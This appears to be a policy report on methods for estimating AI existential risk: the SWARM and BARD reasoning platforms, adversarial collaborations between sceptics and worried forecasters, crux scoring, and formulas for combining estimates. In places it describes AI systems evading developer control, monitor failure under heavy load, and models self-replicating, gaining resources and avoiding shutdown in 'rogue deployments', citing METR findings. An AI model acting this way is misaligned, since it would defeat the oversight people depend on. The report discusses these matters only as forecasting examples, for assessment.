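Markers gave points for correct answers and for specific observations that a good justification should include. The table shows BARD's advantage, measured in standard deviations of the scores of people working alone.

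| Problem | Main difficulty | BARD's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking and cancer | An introductory exercise | 1.6 |
| Kernel error | Explaining away | 2.2 |
| Cyberattack | Evidence that shares a flaw | 1.4 |

The markers could often recognise BARD reports by their layout. To check for favouritism, the researchers disguised some reports from each group as reports from the other, and found no effect on the scores.

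These scores come closer to measuring accuracy than SWARM's do, because the problems had correct answers. But the researchers supplied the probabilities needed to reach those answers. In the shutdown example, the question would have included the 10%, the 20% and the four alarm rates, and the teams would only have had to work out what followed. Carlsmith's premises are hard to judge mainly because nobody can supply those numbers.

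BARD could still help a panel combine its estimates for the premises. The tables require a probability for each premise given its causes, so members would find it harder to mistakenly treat a late premise as independent of the earlier ones.

### A better method or more people?

A team has an advantage over one person even without special software. If five people write separate reports, the scores follow a bell curve, and the group can tell which report is best and submits only that one, the submitted report will on average score 1.16 standard deviations above a typical one. BARD teams had an average of 5.2 active members each week, so choosing well among separate reports could have produced most of their advantage on the cyberattack problem and about half of it on the kernel error problem.

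In the first of two other experiments by the BARD team, people working alone with BARD beat people working alone with Microsoft Word and general advice on critical thinking by 0.8 standard deviations. BARD's networks, training or report templates must have helped, because group size can't explain that difference.

The second experiment tested the exchange between members. People chose variables and arrows for a network, looked at networks that supposedly came from teammates, and revised their own. Their networks improved by 0.5 to 1.3 standard deviations. The researchers had collected and selected the teammates' networks beforehand, though, and a real team might offer worse ones. They also compared the revised networks with the same people's first attempts, so a second try may have helped by itself.

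These gains cannot be reliably added together, because the tasks and comparisons differed. An experiment comparing BARD teams with equally large teams using Google Docs would settle the matter. The researchers did not run it, partly because they lacked resources and partly because IARPA gave it a lower priority. They think it highly unlikely that the Google Docs teams would have won. They may well be right, but the ministry will use a group whatever software it chooses, so it needs to know how much better BARD is than a shared document.

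Team size made a large difference on SWARM. In *Measuring Quality of General Reasoning*, Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2022) collected 279 justifications that SWARM teams had written for their answers to problems. Raters read two at a time and chose which answer was better justified. Novices preferred the work of 21-person teams to that of five-person teams 82% of the time, and experts 85%. Those preferences correspond to differences of 1.29 and 1.47 standard deviations, about the same as SWARM's advantage over analysts' normal methods.

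There were only four teams of each of those sizes, though, and some of the problems favoured large teams. In one, teams had to work out where a photograph was taken, and a member who recognised São Paulo's phone booths could convince the others with a link to a street view. Adding members helps on such problems because any of them might know the answer and be able to prove it. Carlsmith's fifth premise can't be settled this way.

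*Pre-screening workers to overcome bias amplification in online labour markets* (Vercammen, Marcoci and Burgman, 2021) points out that extra people may not help against biases that most of them share. On one of the SWARM probability problems, only 7% of the teams' answers were correct, so a vote among the teams would probably have failed. The ministry should therefore invite more people to gather evidence, and use a tool like BARD to combine it correctly.

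### The independent test that failed

IARPA arranged for separate testers to compare all four platforms with people working alone. The testers relied on many volunteers who received no significant pay. So many volunteers dropped out, whichever platform they were using, that the testers ended the experiment early without any statistically useful data. Platforms with longer training lost more people during it.

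As a result, the main evidence for SWARM and BARD comes from the teams that built them. The failed test suggests that the platforms are hard to use without paid or committed participants, but it isn't evidence that they fail to improve reasoning. In pilot studies for the BARD experiment, up to half the participants left each week. Korb and colleagues reduced weekly losses to about 10% by paying people, scheduling two-hour team sessions and offering online seminars, but about half the participants had still left by the end. BARD submitted a fifth of the team reports automatically because the facilitators hadn't submitted them.

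Dropout also makes the results harder to interpret. The analysis of the last problem included 21 of the original 25 teams but only 23 of the 58 people working alone, since a team can carry on after losing members. BARD's true advantage is larger than it looks if the weaker individuals were more likely to give up, because that left an unusually strong comparison group, and smaller if the most able individuals were too busy to continue.

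Wright tried SWARM in an Australian government workplace and in an analysis competition. He concluded that technical and cultural problems hindered its use in everyday intelligence work, and that it was more immediately useful for training.

A ministry that uses such a platform should pay its panelists, book their time in advance and keep the training to a few hours. Otherwise, the people who finish may be mostly those who care most about AI risk, and their views may differ from those of the people who dropped out.

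### How reliably people score reasoning

The US intelligence agencies have a scoring guide for their written standards, with most criteria, such as the treatment of sources or alternatives, rated poor, fair, good or excellent. During CREATE, 15 people used eight of the guide's nine criteria to score 64 reports from SWARM's early testing. All the raters had experience marking essays, and they practised together for two hours first.

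The table shows how consistent the scores were. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and a value near 0 means that a report's score depended almost entirely on who rated it.

| Raters per report | Reliability of their average score | Usual description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | Poor |
| 2 | 0.50 | Fair |
| 3 | 0.61 | Good |
| 15 | 0.90 | Excellent |

If the ministry asked one reviewer to compare two reports on AI risk, another reviewer might easily prefer the other report. The ministry should therefore use at least three reviewers and average their scores. Dropping the criterion on charts and other visual material raised the figure for three reviewers from 0.61 to 0.76, so improving the scoring guide can help as much as adding reviewers.

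Averaging doesn't remove faults in the guide. Raters complained that it rewarded headings, and that a writer could score lower for explaining a probability badly than for not explaining it at all. One criterion also gave more points for unconditional judgments than for conditional ones. This would be a serious fault for AI risk, because a careful writer may need to say "if progress is rapid" or "given that the earlier premises hold". The ministry should remove that criterion before scoring anything.

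### Does better reasoning lead to more accurate answers?

Reliable scores are of limited use for forecasting unless well-reasoned reports are more accurate than others. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* separates the question of accuracy from whether raters apply the standards consistently. The ratings in Marcoci and colleagues' study provide some evidence on accuracy, because all the problems in that study had correct answers.

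When one team's answer was closer to the truth than another's, novices preferred the more accurate team's justification 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Six experts trained in logic or the psychology of reasoning preferred it 78% of the time.

This is encouraging, but the raters had also read the problems. A rater who can solve a logic puzzle will prefer an argument for the right solution, so the figures may partly measure how well raters recognised correct answers. On the probability problem that hardly any team solved, novices chose the more accurate team 55% of the time and experts 45%, which is close to chance. But when teams had to identify the source of a document, novices chose the more accurate team 77% of the time, even though only 17% of the teams' answers were correct. A correct source may be easier to confirm once someone has named it.

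Estimating the risk from AI is more like the probability problem, since readers may not recognise a right answer. A high score for a report on loss of control therefore suggests that its reasoning is well explained, but is only weak evidence that its probability estimate is right.

### One AI risk claim on such a platform

Suppose the ministry gives its panel this claim: "If an AI system starts evading its developer's control, the developer will notice before it does a billion dollars of damage." Three members write rival analyses. One gives the claim an 85% probability, because developers keep logs and run several monitors. The engineer gives it 50% and attaches the results of a test in which a monitor failed under heavy load. The third argues that the answer depends on where the system is running, since the developer can't watch copies on other people's computers.

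An economist asks how often the load gets that heavy. The engineer replies that it happens on most days, and the author of the first analysis lowers the 85% to 70%. The third analysis gets the best ratings, and the group edits it into a report of a few pages with:

- definitions of "notice" and "damage"
- separate probabilities for systems on the developer's own computers and for copies elsewhere
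- the strongest arguments for a higher and a lower probability
- the main assumptions, including that the monitors don't all fail together
- the missing information that would help most, such as a load test by an outside laboratory

A small Bayesian network would show how much it matters whether the monitors fail independently. If two monitors each miss 20% of incidents for unrelated reasons, 4% of incidents get past both. If all their failures happen because heavy load disables both at once, 20% get past both.

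The probabilities in the report would come mainly from the author of the winning draft, so the ministry should collect everyone's private estimates before and after the exercise, as in the IDEA protocol. It should also publish the losing analyses as an appendix, because people may rate a draft highly when they like its conclusion. On a panel with seven worried members and five sceptics, the sceptics' best argument could then drop out of the report. If the outside laboratory later runs its load test, readers can check all three analyses against the result.

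## Joint projects between people who disagree about AI risk

In an *adversarial collaboration*, people on opposite sides of a question study their disagreement together. They try to state each other's views fairly, then agree on what evidence would change their minds. By contrast, a group that votes on rival drafts can produce a single report without its members disagreeing any less.

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought together people with opposing views of AI risk for months of discussion. Both times, the two sides disagreed almost as much at the end as at the start. But the second project produced a detailed record of why they disagreed and which events before 2030 they expected would change their estimates. At least one of those events has since happened.

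### The 2022 tournament

The first attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, but sources differ on whether they were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts or the reverse. The institute has since scored the tournament's short-run forecasts.

The tournament had four stages:

1. Participants made forecasts alone and explained them.
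2. They discussed the questions in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters.
3. The organisers merged these teams, so that experts and superforecasters had to argue with each other.
4. Each merged team saw another team's forecasts and reasons, and members could revise their own a last time.

The organisers gave prizes for accuracy and persuasive explanations. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so on long-run questions the organisers rewarded people for predicting other participants' forecasts.

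| Median estimate by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, reported that four months of discussion did not materially change the views of either superforecasters or experts. The two groups' near-term forecasts were much closer. Superforecasters expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected 2030. Both dates were too late, but the five-year difference does little to explain the eightfold difference in their estimates of extinction risk.

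Critics suggested more ordinary reasons why the debate had failed. Many participants might never have heard the arguments for AI extinction before. One participant said teams had talked less and less as the months went on, and another said the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a smaller, more intensive project that was partly a test of these criticisms. A version was published in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

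### Eight weeks with 22 people

The follow-up ran in April and May 2023 with eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had argued well for their forecasts. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them.

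Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and then looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their estimates. Most other discussion was on an online forum. The sceptics also had extra reading on AI risk and three question sessions with specialists, so the worried side's arguments were considered more fully than in the tournament. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the median worried participant.

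Rosenberg and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, either fewer than a million people are alive or the world economy is smaller than $1 trillion a year. This definition excludes a world run by machines in which nobody dies, so the estimates below are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's 5%.

| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
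|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried participants, median | 25% | 20% |
| Worried participants, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by five percentage points, nearly all of it because worried participants became less worried. Six of them lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six cited how governments and the public were responding to AI, and one of these three had gone from 60% to 30%. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians were starting to take AI risk seriously. A fourth had moved some probability to an AI takeover that the definition excluded. A fifth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, and the sixth gave no reason. The debate itself therefore probably accounts for only a small part of the five points.

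Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, while a sixth apparent increase only corrected a typing error.

When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of people within five years, the two sides' median estimates were 32% and 1%. So they disagreed about more than whether a few people would survive.

### Did the two sides understand each other?

Each side could state the other's case, which suggests that they hadn't simply misunderstood each other. At the end of the project, participants listed the best arguments for both sides, and the two groups' lists largely matched. Worried participants knew the sceptics thought that killing everyone would be very hard and that the case for AI risk was mostly theoretical. Sceptics knew the worried group thought that AI was improving fast and that nobody knew how to make advanced systems safe.

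The worried participants argued that many things would have to go *right* for humanity to survive. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the sceptics had left this argument out of their account of the worried side's case. The worried participants had included the sceptics' leading argument, that many things would have to go *wrong* for humanity to die out, in their account of the sceptics' case. The sceptics may have understood each argument for AI risk without seeing that the other side started from the opposite default assumption.

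Rosenberg and colleagues called these results "moderate evidence" against misunderstanding in one part of their report and "strong evidence" in another. "Moderate" seems right, because the researchers themselves compared the lists and some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them. A stricter test would be to mix real statements from each side with the other side's imitations and see whether anyone could tell them apart.

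### How to score a crux

The two sides may have expected different things to happen in the next few years. If so, learning the answer to a good forecasting question about those years should bring their views closer. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for such questions, and the researchers turned the most promising into forecasts.

A question's value depends on how much its answer would change someone's estimate and how likely each answer is. Suppose a member of the ministry's panel puts the risk of catastrophe at 5%. The member thinks there is a 20% chance that, by 2030, an outside laboratory will catch an AI model copying itself to another company's servers. If that happens, the member's estimate will rise to 9%, and if it doesn't, the estimate will fall to 4%. The numbers are consistent, because 0.2 × 9% + 0.8 × 4% = 5%. The expected change is:

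0.2 × 4 points + 0.8 × 1 point = 1.6 points

An event that would triple the member's estimate but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening would be a much worse crux.

Rosenberg and colleagues used a logarithmic version of this measure, because they thought a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% often mattered more than one from 15% to 18%. If someone's risk estimate is *p* now and would be *q* after an answer, the size of the change is:

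D(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The *value of information* is the average of this quantity over the two answers:

Value = P(yes) × D(risk if yes, p) + P(no) × D(risk if no, p)

They then divided the result by the score of a perfect question, one whose answer would reveal whether the catastrophe will happen. The panel member's crux scores 1.8% of that maximum, but this figure depends heavily on the measure. If questions were scored by the average change in the member's estimate in percentage points, a perfect question would score 9.5 points and the same crux would get 17% of that. The study's percentages are good for ranking questions but can make useful ones look trivial.

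Each participant's highest-scoring question reached a median of 5.3% of the maximum score among worried participants and 9.5% among sceptics. The table shows five of the questions, with each side's median answers. Before considering any of them, the median worried participant put the risk at 25% and the median sceptic at 0.10%.

| Event by 2030 | Worried: chance of event | Worried: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
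|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| At least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| Superforecasters' median for AI extinction reaches 5% | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematics problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |

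Some popular topics were useless as cruxes. The median participant on each side would not change their estimate of the risk after finding out whether the US economy grew by 4% a year or whether the US government required companies to test AI systems before deployment.

### Why the best crux closed so little of the gap

To find questions that would bring the sides together, Rosenberg and colleagues paired every sceptic with every worried participant, making 121 pairs. For each pair, they compared the current disagreement with the disagreement the two should expect after learning a question's answer. The best question was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". It was the most useful question for 49 of the pairs.

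Blake and Yael, as the study calls them, were the median pair on this question.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (worried) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Chance that they do | 15% | 31.5% | |

The study combined the two chances in the last row by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 22%. With that weight, the expected gap is about 21.7 points, one point less than now. Rosenberg and colleagues reported 21.48 points, a reduction of 5.35%. They seem to have applied the percentage from their logarithmic measure to a gap in percentage points, but the difference is small. By either figure, the best question they found would remove about a twentieth of this pair's disagreement.

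The expected convergence comes entirely from the case in which the evaluators find no dangerous abilities and Yael becomes less worried. If they did find such abilities, Yael would become more worried and Blake would hardly react, so the gap would grow to 30 points. Blake was less responsive than most sceptics, though. The median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% after such a finding.

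No single question could have been expected to narrow the disagreement much more, because a person's current estimate limits how far they can expect to change their mind. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or higher, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. If two people both expected an event to bring them together, much of their disagreement would already be gone. Several surprises in a row might still narrow it further, but the researchers did not ask about combinations.

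The individual answers were also shaky. Participants made most of these forecasts in about ten minutes. In one, the median worried participant put the risk at 37% if AI caused two disasters of increasing size by 2030. When participants spent about an hour on the same question, the median was 17%, so the disasters went from raising the estimated risk to slightly lowering it. A ministry that wants to use cruxes should allow an hour for each and ask about far fewer than 33.

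### What has happened since

The METR question remains open, though the evidence has moved towards "yes". METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave METR access to their most capable internal models. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR concluded that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start "minimal rogue deployments", in which they would pursue their own goals, such as getting more computing power. But a researcher who looked for weaknesses inside Anthropic found that the models were very bad at key parts of the process.

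This result probably doesn't settle the 2023 question, which requires evidence of all three abilities in real or closely simulated conditions. Starting a small unauthorised deployment is easier than keeping one going while people try to shut it down.

Real incidents have also reached the US Senate, where METR's president told a subcommittee about one involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Many of the sceptics had said they wanted real demonstrations rather than theory, and incidents like this are closer to that than anything they saw in 2023.

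The mathematics question appears to have resolved as "yes". Its list included the six Millennium Prize problems still unsolved in 2023. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reported that independent mathematicians had confirmed the 17-million-line proof with several proof-checking programs. OpenAI had released a solution to another, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September.

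Both sides had thought this unlikely by 2030, and the worried participants had given it a lower chance than the sceptics. Neither side expected it to change their view of the risk much. Williams, however, asked whether the proof was a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Participants may have treated it as a narrow mathematical feat because it was still hypothetical, and might react differently now that it has happened.

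Some evidence suggests that people predict their own reactions badly. Worried participants mostly said that particular AI policies would change their estimates little, yet several lowered them during the project because of new political attention to AI. Nobody seems to have surveyed the 22 participants again. The institute could ask them what they think of the risk now and compare their answers with the updates they predicted in 2023. Superforecasters in its monthly panel have raised their forecasts of AI's impact, but they are a different group answering a different question.

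### Closer agreement over a thousand years

The two sides agreed much more about the distant future. Both thought that AI able to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work would probably exist by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the worried group. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics.

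Sceptics gave several reasons for the long delay. Some important tasks might still need people, just as self-driving cars still needed them for the last few driving situations. Robots might lag behind software, which would make it hard for AI to control physical resources. People might also choose not to deploy powerful AI widely. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance, and the median worried participant gave it 4%.

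Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| When a bad outcome happens | Worried participants | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

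The rows are separate medians, so they don't add up exactly.

Surprisingly, people who put the chance of existential catastrophe this century at 0.1% gave a 30% chance of something terrible eventually. Part of the agreement comes from the broader definition. On the narrower question of extinction caused deliberately by an AI system before 2100, the two sides' medians were still 12% and 0.02%. A forecast for the year 3023 is also even harder to check than one for 2100, so neither side risked much by giving a moderate number.

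The result still matters to the ministry because it shifts the argument from whether AI could ever be dangerous to how quickly danger would follow powerful AI. If the sceptics are right, there may be centuries to learn how to control AI, and waiting for better evidence would do little harm, but if the worried group is right, the decisive period has already begun. A panel could therefore make more progress by discussing this timing than by debating whether the danger is possible.

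### Different defaults

Some of the disagreement went beyond AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that complicated predictions fail, so they wanted strong evidence before believing in a sudden catastrophe. The worried participants started from the fact that humans wiped out many large mammals after spreading to new continents, and they saw no reason to expect better treatment from something cleverer than humans. One of them described the two styles as "default-success" and "default-failure".

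Each side also relied on its own authorities. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried. For the worried group, it was whether safety researchers would become less worried, but the median sceptic would not change their estimate if that happened. For some pairs, answering that question would increase disagreement. "Riley", a worried participant who put the risk at 30%, would rise to about 34% if the researchers did not halve their estimates, while "Claire", a sceptic, would stay near zero either way.

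Rosenberg and colleagues thought participants were probably not planning to copy their peers. A superforecaster who learns in 2030 that other superforecasters have become worried can reasonably infer that convincing evidence has appeared. But the sceptics did not make the same inference about safety researchers, which suggests they distrusted how the researchers reasoned and not just their current facts.

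The worried group was more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, despite the known problems with such arguments. A reader of the institute's summary objected that this is a difference in worldview only if the group reasons the same way about other subjects. If its members trust long arguments only about AI, that looks more like special pleading. The project's results can't show which is true, because all its questions were about AI. The ministry could include a few unrelated questions, for example about new energy technologies, to see whether the same people favour theory there too.

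### Why didn't they converge?

People who start with very different probabilities can stay far apart even when everyone reasons well. Suppose both sides accept a piece of evidence that is three times as likely to appear if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. Someone at 25% should move to 50%, and someone at 0.1% should move to 0.3%, which roughly doubles the gap between them. To go from 0.1% to 25%, the sceptic would need evidence that favours catastrophe by a factor of about 330, and an online discussion is unlikely to provide it.

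Karger and colleagues preferred to explain the tournament's results by confirmation bias. They argued that people seek out evidence for their own views more freely when nobody will be able to prove them wrong. In support, they reported that the people most convinced of AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other participants were.

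This evidence fits motivated reasoning, but it also fits other explanations. Someone who believes that danger begins when AI surpasses humans would reasonably give ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for later. People who overestimate how many others share their view may know mostly like-minded people. Sceptics can have motives too, since superforecasters built their reputations partly on resisting dramatic stories.

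Lack of time seems a weaker explanation. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the 2023 project, and their median estimate moved by 0.02 percentage points. Rosenberg and colleagues suggested that future projects could last longer and include in-person meetings. That might help, but the ministry should not expect a weekend meeting to change views much, given how little they moved over eight weeks.

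The remaining possibility is that the participants were right not to change their views much, because they learned little that was relevant to the question. Most of them already knew the main arguments. Events during those two months, such as governments' reaction to GPT-4, seem to have changed more minds than the debate did. That would make sense if participants were waiting for evidence and mostly heard opinions.

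But it doesn't fully justify the sceptics' very low numbers. If the evidence is weak, they should give some weight to the fact that other careful people disagree. Someone who sees a 5% chance that the worried group's estimate of 20% is right should put the risk at 1% or higher for that reason alone. A final estimate of 0.12% implies at most a 0.6% chance that the worried group is right. A sceptic could reply that predictions of catastrophe have a bad enough record to justify so little weight, and that giving every alarming theory a 5% chance would make people afraid of everything. The argument applies less to a worried participant at 20%, since that estimate can already include a good chance that the sceptics are right.

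Different defaults and weak evidence can probably explain most of the deadlock without assuming that anyone argued in bad faith. If participants were waiting for evidence, their estimates should move roughly as they predicted when the cruxes resolve, whereas participants who were protecting their views will find reasons why the answers don't count. To help tell the difference later, the ministry can have its panelists write down, with a date, what would change their estimates and by how much.

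### Other ways to work with opponents

Adversarial collaborators in other fields can often agree on an experiment to test their disagreement, but a panel on AI catastrophe can't. So if few panelists change their minds, that doesn't mean the panel failed.

Barbara Mellers and colleagues have used AI to assist an adversarial collaboration. Such help could make the method much less work. In 2023, researchers moderated about 35 hour-long calls and sorted through 250 suggested cruxes by hand. They also had to discard 13 forecasts because the numbers contradicted one another. A language model could detect such contradictions immediately and show two participants how much of their disagreement a proposed question would remove. The final judgment on whether a summary of someone's view is fair should be left to that person rather than the model, especially when the subject is the danger of AI.

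A joint statement is less demanding, because people don't have to change their estimates. In 2025, the team behind the *AI 2027* scenario and the two computer scientists who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that expects AI to change society gradually, published a list of points they agreed on. They agreed, for example, that nobody has yet found a way to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, and that governments need to be able to follow what AI companies are doing.

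Such a list can leave out the hardest disagreements, and it doesn't show that the shared points are true. But it may be more useful to a ministry than a compromise probability that nobody believes. One of the 2023 sceptics thought the policy response should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%, since either was far too high. The ministry should therefore ask its panelists which measures they would support at their own estimates. If the two halves of the panel choose mostly the same measures, the ministry can act on those even if the panelists still disagree about the probability.

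## Combining the estimates and checking them before the outcome is known

After months of discussion, some of the ministry's panelists may still give estimates near 0.1% and others near 20%, and the ministry has to report something. The formula it uses to combine their estimates can change the answer more than the discussion did. Nobody can compare the result with the outcome yet, but several indirect checks can show that an estimate, or the method behind it, deserves less trust.

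### The formulas

Suppose *n* members give probabilities p₁, p₂ … pₙ. There are four common ways to combine them:

- The *mean* is (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n.
- The *median* is the middle estimate once they are in order.
- For the *geometric mean of odds*, convert each probability to odds, p ÷ (1 − p), then multiply the odds together and take the *n*th root. If the result is O, the group's probability is O ÷ (1 + O).
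- *Performance weighting* gives w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ, where the weights add up to 1 and people with better records get larger ones.

The table shows the first three applied to the final estimates of the five-member Delphi panel and to two camps of equal size, each assigned its median estimate from the 2023 adversarial collaboration.

| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
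| 1%, 1%, 3%, 8%, 25% | 7.6% | 3% | 3.8% |
| 0.12% and 20% | 10.1% | Depends on which camp is larger | 1.7% |

The arithmetic mean makes sense if one member is right and nobody knows which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and has no idea whom to trust. If each is equally likely to be right, the probability is half of 1% plus half of 10%, or 5.5%. The geometric mean of odds would give 3.2%.

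A few high estimates dominate the mean. If the Delphi panel's two members at 1% had instead said 0.001%, a thousand times lower, the mean would have fallen only to 7.2%, while the geometric mean of odds would have fallen from 3.8% to 0.25%. The geometric mean has the opposite weakness, since a single answer of zero makes the group's estimate zero.

The main argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it handles new evidence consistently. Suppose the panel learns something that triples everyone's odds of catastrophe. The geometric mean rises to 10.5% whether the members update before or after combining their estimates. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities gives 17% if they update first and 20% if they combine first.

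The median is the hardest for one person to distort. If the member who said 25% had said 99%, the median would still be 3%. But when a panel splits into two camps, a single member changing sides can move the median from one camp's answer to the other's.

None of these formulas can give an answer outside the range of the members' estimates, even though the right answer is sometimes outside it. For example, if two members both start at 5% and each learns a different fact that triples the odds, both end at about 14%, so any average is also about 14%. If the facts are independent and the members share them, both should reach about 32%. This is a good reason to exchange information before averaging.

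### When to report more than one number

For the two camps, the mean is six times the geometric mean of odds, and neither figure is close to what anyone on the panel believes. A minister who reads "10%" will picture a moderately worried panel, when half of it thinks the danger is remote and half thinks it is enormous. The ministry should report each camp's median, its size, and its members' main reasons.

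A single number is easier to defend when the estimates form one cluster and everyone has answered the same question. Even then, the ministry should choose its formula for combining the estimates before it sees them. Otherwise an official who wants a reassuring report can pick whichever formula gives the lowest figure, since there are respectable arguments for each one.

### Giving more weight to better forecasters

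Performance weighting has a long record on questions that experts can eventually check. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) drew on 107 expert panels with an average of eleven members. The experts gave a range and a median for quantities in their field, including about fourteen *calibration variables*, whose true values the organisers knew or would soon learn. For a well-calibrated expert, the true value falls below the range 5% of the time, above it 5% of the time, and between the median and each end of the range 45% of the time. Experts who came closer to this pattern got more weight.

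Cooke compared three ways of combining the answers in 49 of the panels. He measured each error as a multiple of the true value, so a forecast of 30 for something that turned out to be 10 has an error of 2.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Combine the experts' full distributions, weighted by performance | 2.2 |
| Combine the full distributions, weighted equally | 3.8 |
| Average the experts' medians | 1,472 |

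Averaging the medians did so badly because an expert can be wrong by a factor of a million. If three experts say 10, 12 and 10,000,000, the average is over three million, while the median of their combined distributions will usually be close to 12. The ministry's estimates of damage or computing costs are open to errors this large, but its risk estimates are not, because probabilities can't exceed 100%.

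Cooke also showed that averages of such errors don't stabilize as forecasts accumulate, because enormous new errors keep occurring. A few questions could therefore account for much of the gap between 2.2 and 3.8. However, he reports that performance weights also did better on questions that weren't used to set them.

Cooke then examined 40 panels with at least ten members each and found that agreement among experts was not a sign that they were right. The experts who agreed most with their colleagues about what was plausible tended to be the better ones on panels that were accurate overall, but the worse ones on inaccurate panels. Agreement is therefore informative only to someone who already knows whether the panel is accurate, and the ministry doesn't know that.

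Experts on the same panel also tended to err in the same direction, with an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. If the errors of the ministry's twelve members were that correlated, their combined estimate would be only about as accurate as one from a little more than two independent judges.

Calibration questions are hard to find for AI catastrophe. *The forecasting proficiency test*, by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, estimates that it takes around 100 questions to separate consistent accuracy from luck. Few panels have that many relevant questions with known answers. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy was also almost unrelated to long-run views, so weighting people by it would probably not have moved the group's estimate in any particular direction. The ministry could still use performance weights for single premises. For example, it could test its members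 on past failures of monitoring systems and give those who do best more say about whether developers will notice a misbehaving model.

### Do the answers contradict one another?

A member's estimates can be inconsistent even if nobody knows which of them is wrong. Comparing the product of a member's premises with the total they state directly is one test. Several others are as easy to run:

- The chance of catastrophe by 2100 can't be lower than the chance by 2050.
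- Extinction can't be more likely than an outcome that includes it, such as the death of at least 10% of humanity.
- A member's risk estimates for slow and rapid AI progress, or for each answer to a crux, should average out to their overall estimate once they are weighted by how likely each case is.

Facilitators should test each member's answers, not the group's medians. When a member's answers fail a test, the facilitator should show them the conflict and let them decide what to change.

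Passing these tests is weak evidence of accuracy, because someone who thinks catastrophe is certain and someone who thinks it is impossible can both be consistent.

### Questions that resolve sooner

The panel can also forecast events over the next year or two that bear on the argument. The crux scores from the 2023 project are one way to choose them. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock's *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* suggests another, which is to have skilled forecasters predict one another's judgments of how informative each question would be.

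Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, accept forecasts of this kind and think that a good record of predicting AI milestones is evidence of skill at predicting further ones. But they warn that people often make questions precise by making them trivial. For example, more than 1,300 people on Metaculus had collectively given a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined parity by scores on graduate exams.

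They also argue that a good record is no evidence of how well someone judges very unlikely events. If one forecaster always gives the true probability and a second does the same but never goes below 1%, the second will overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet if the two answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take around a trillion forecasts for their Brier scores to show reliably that the first is better.

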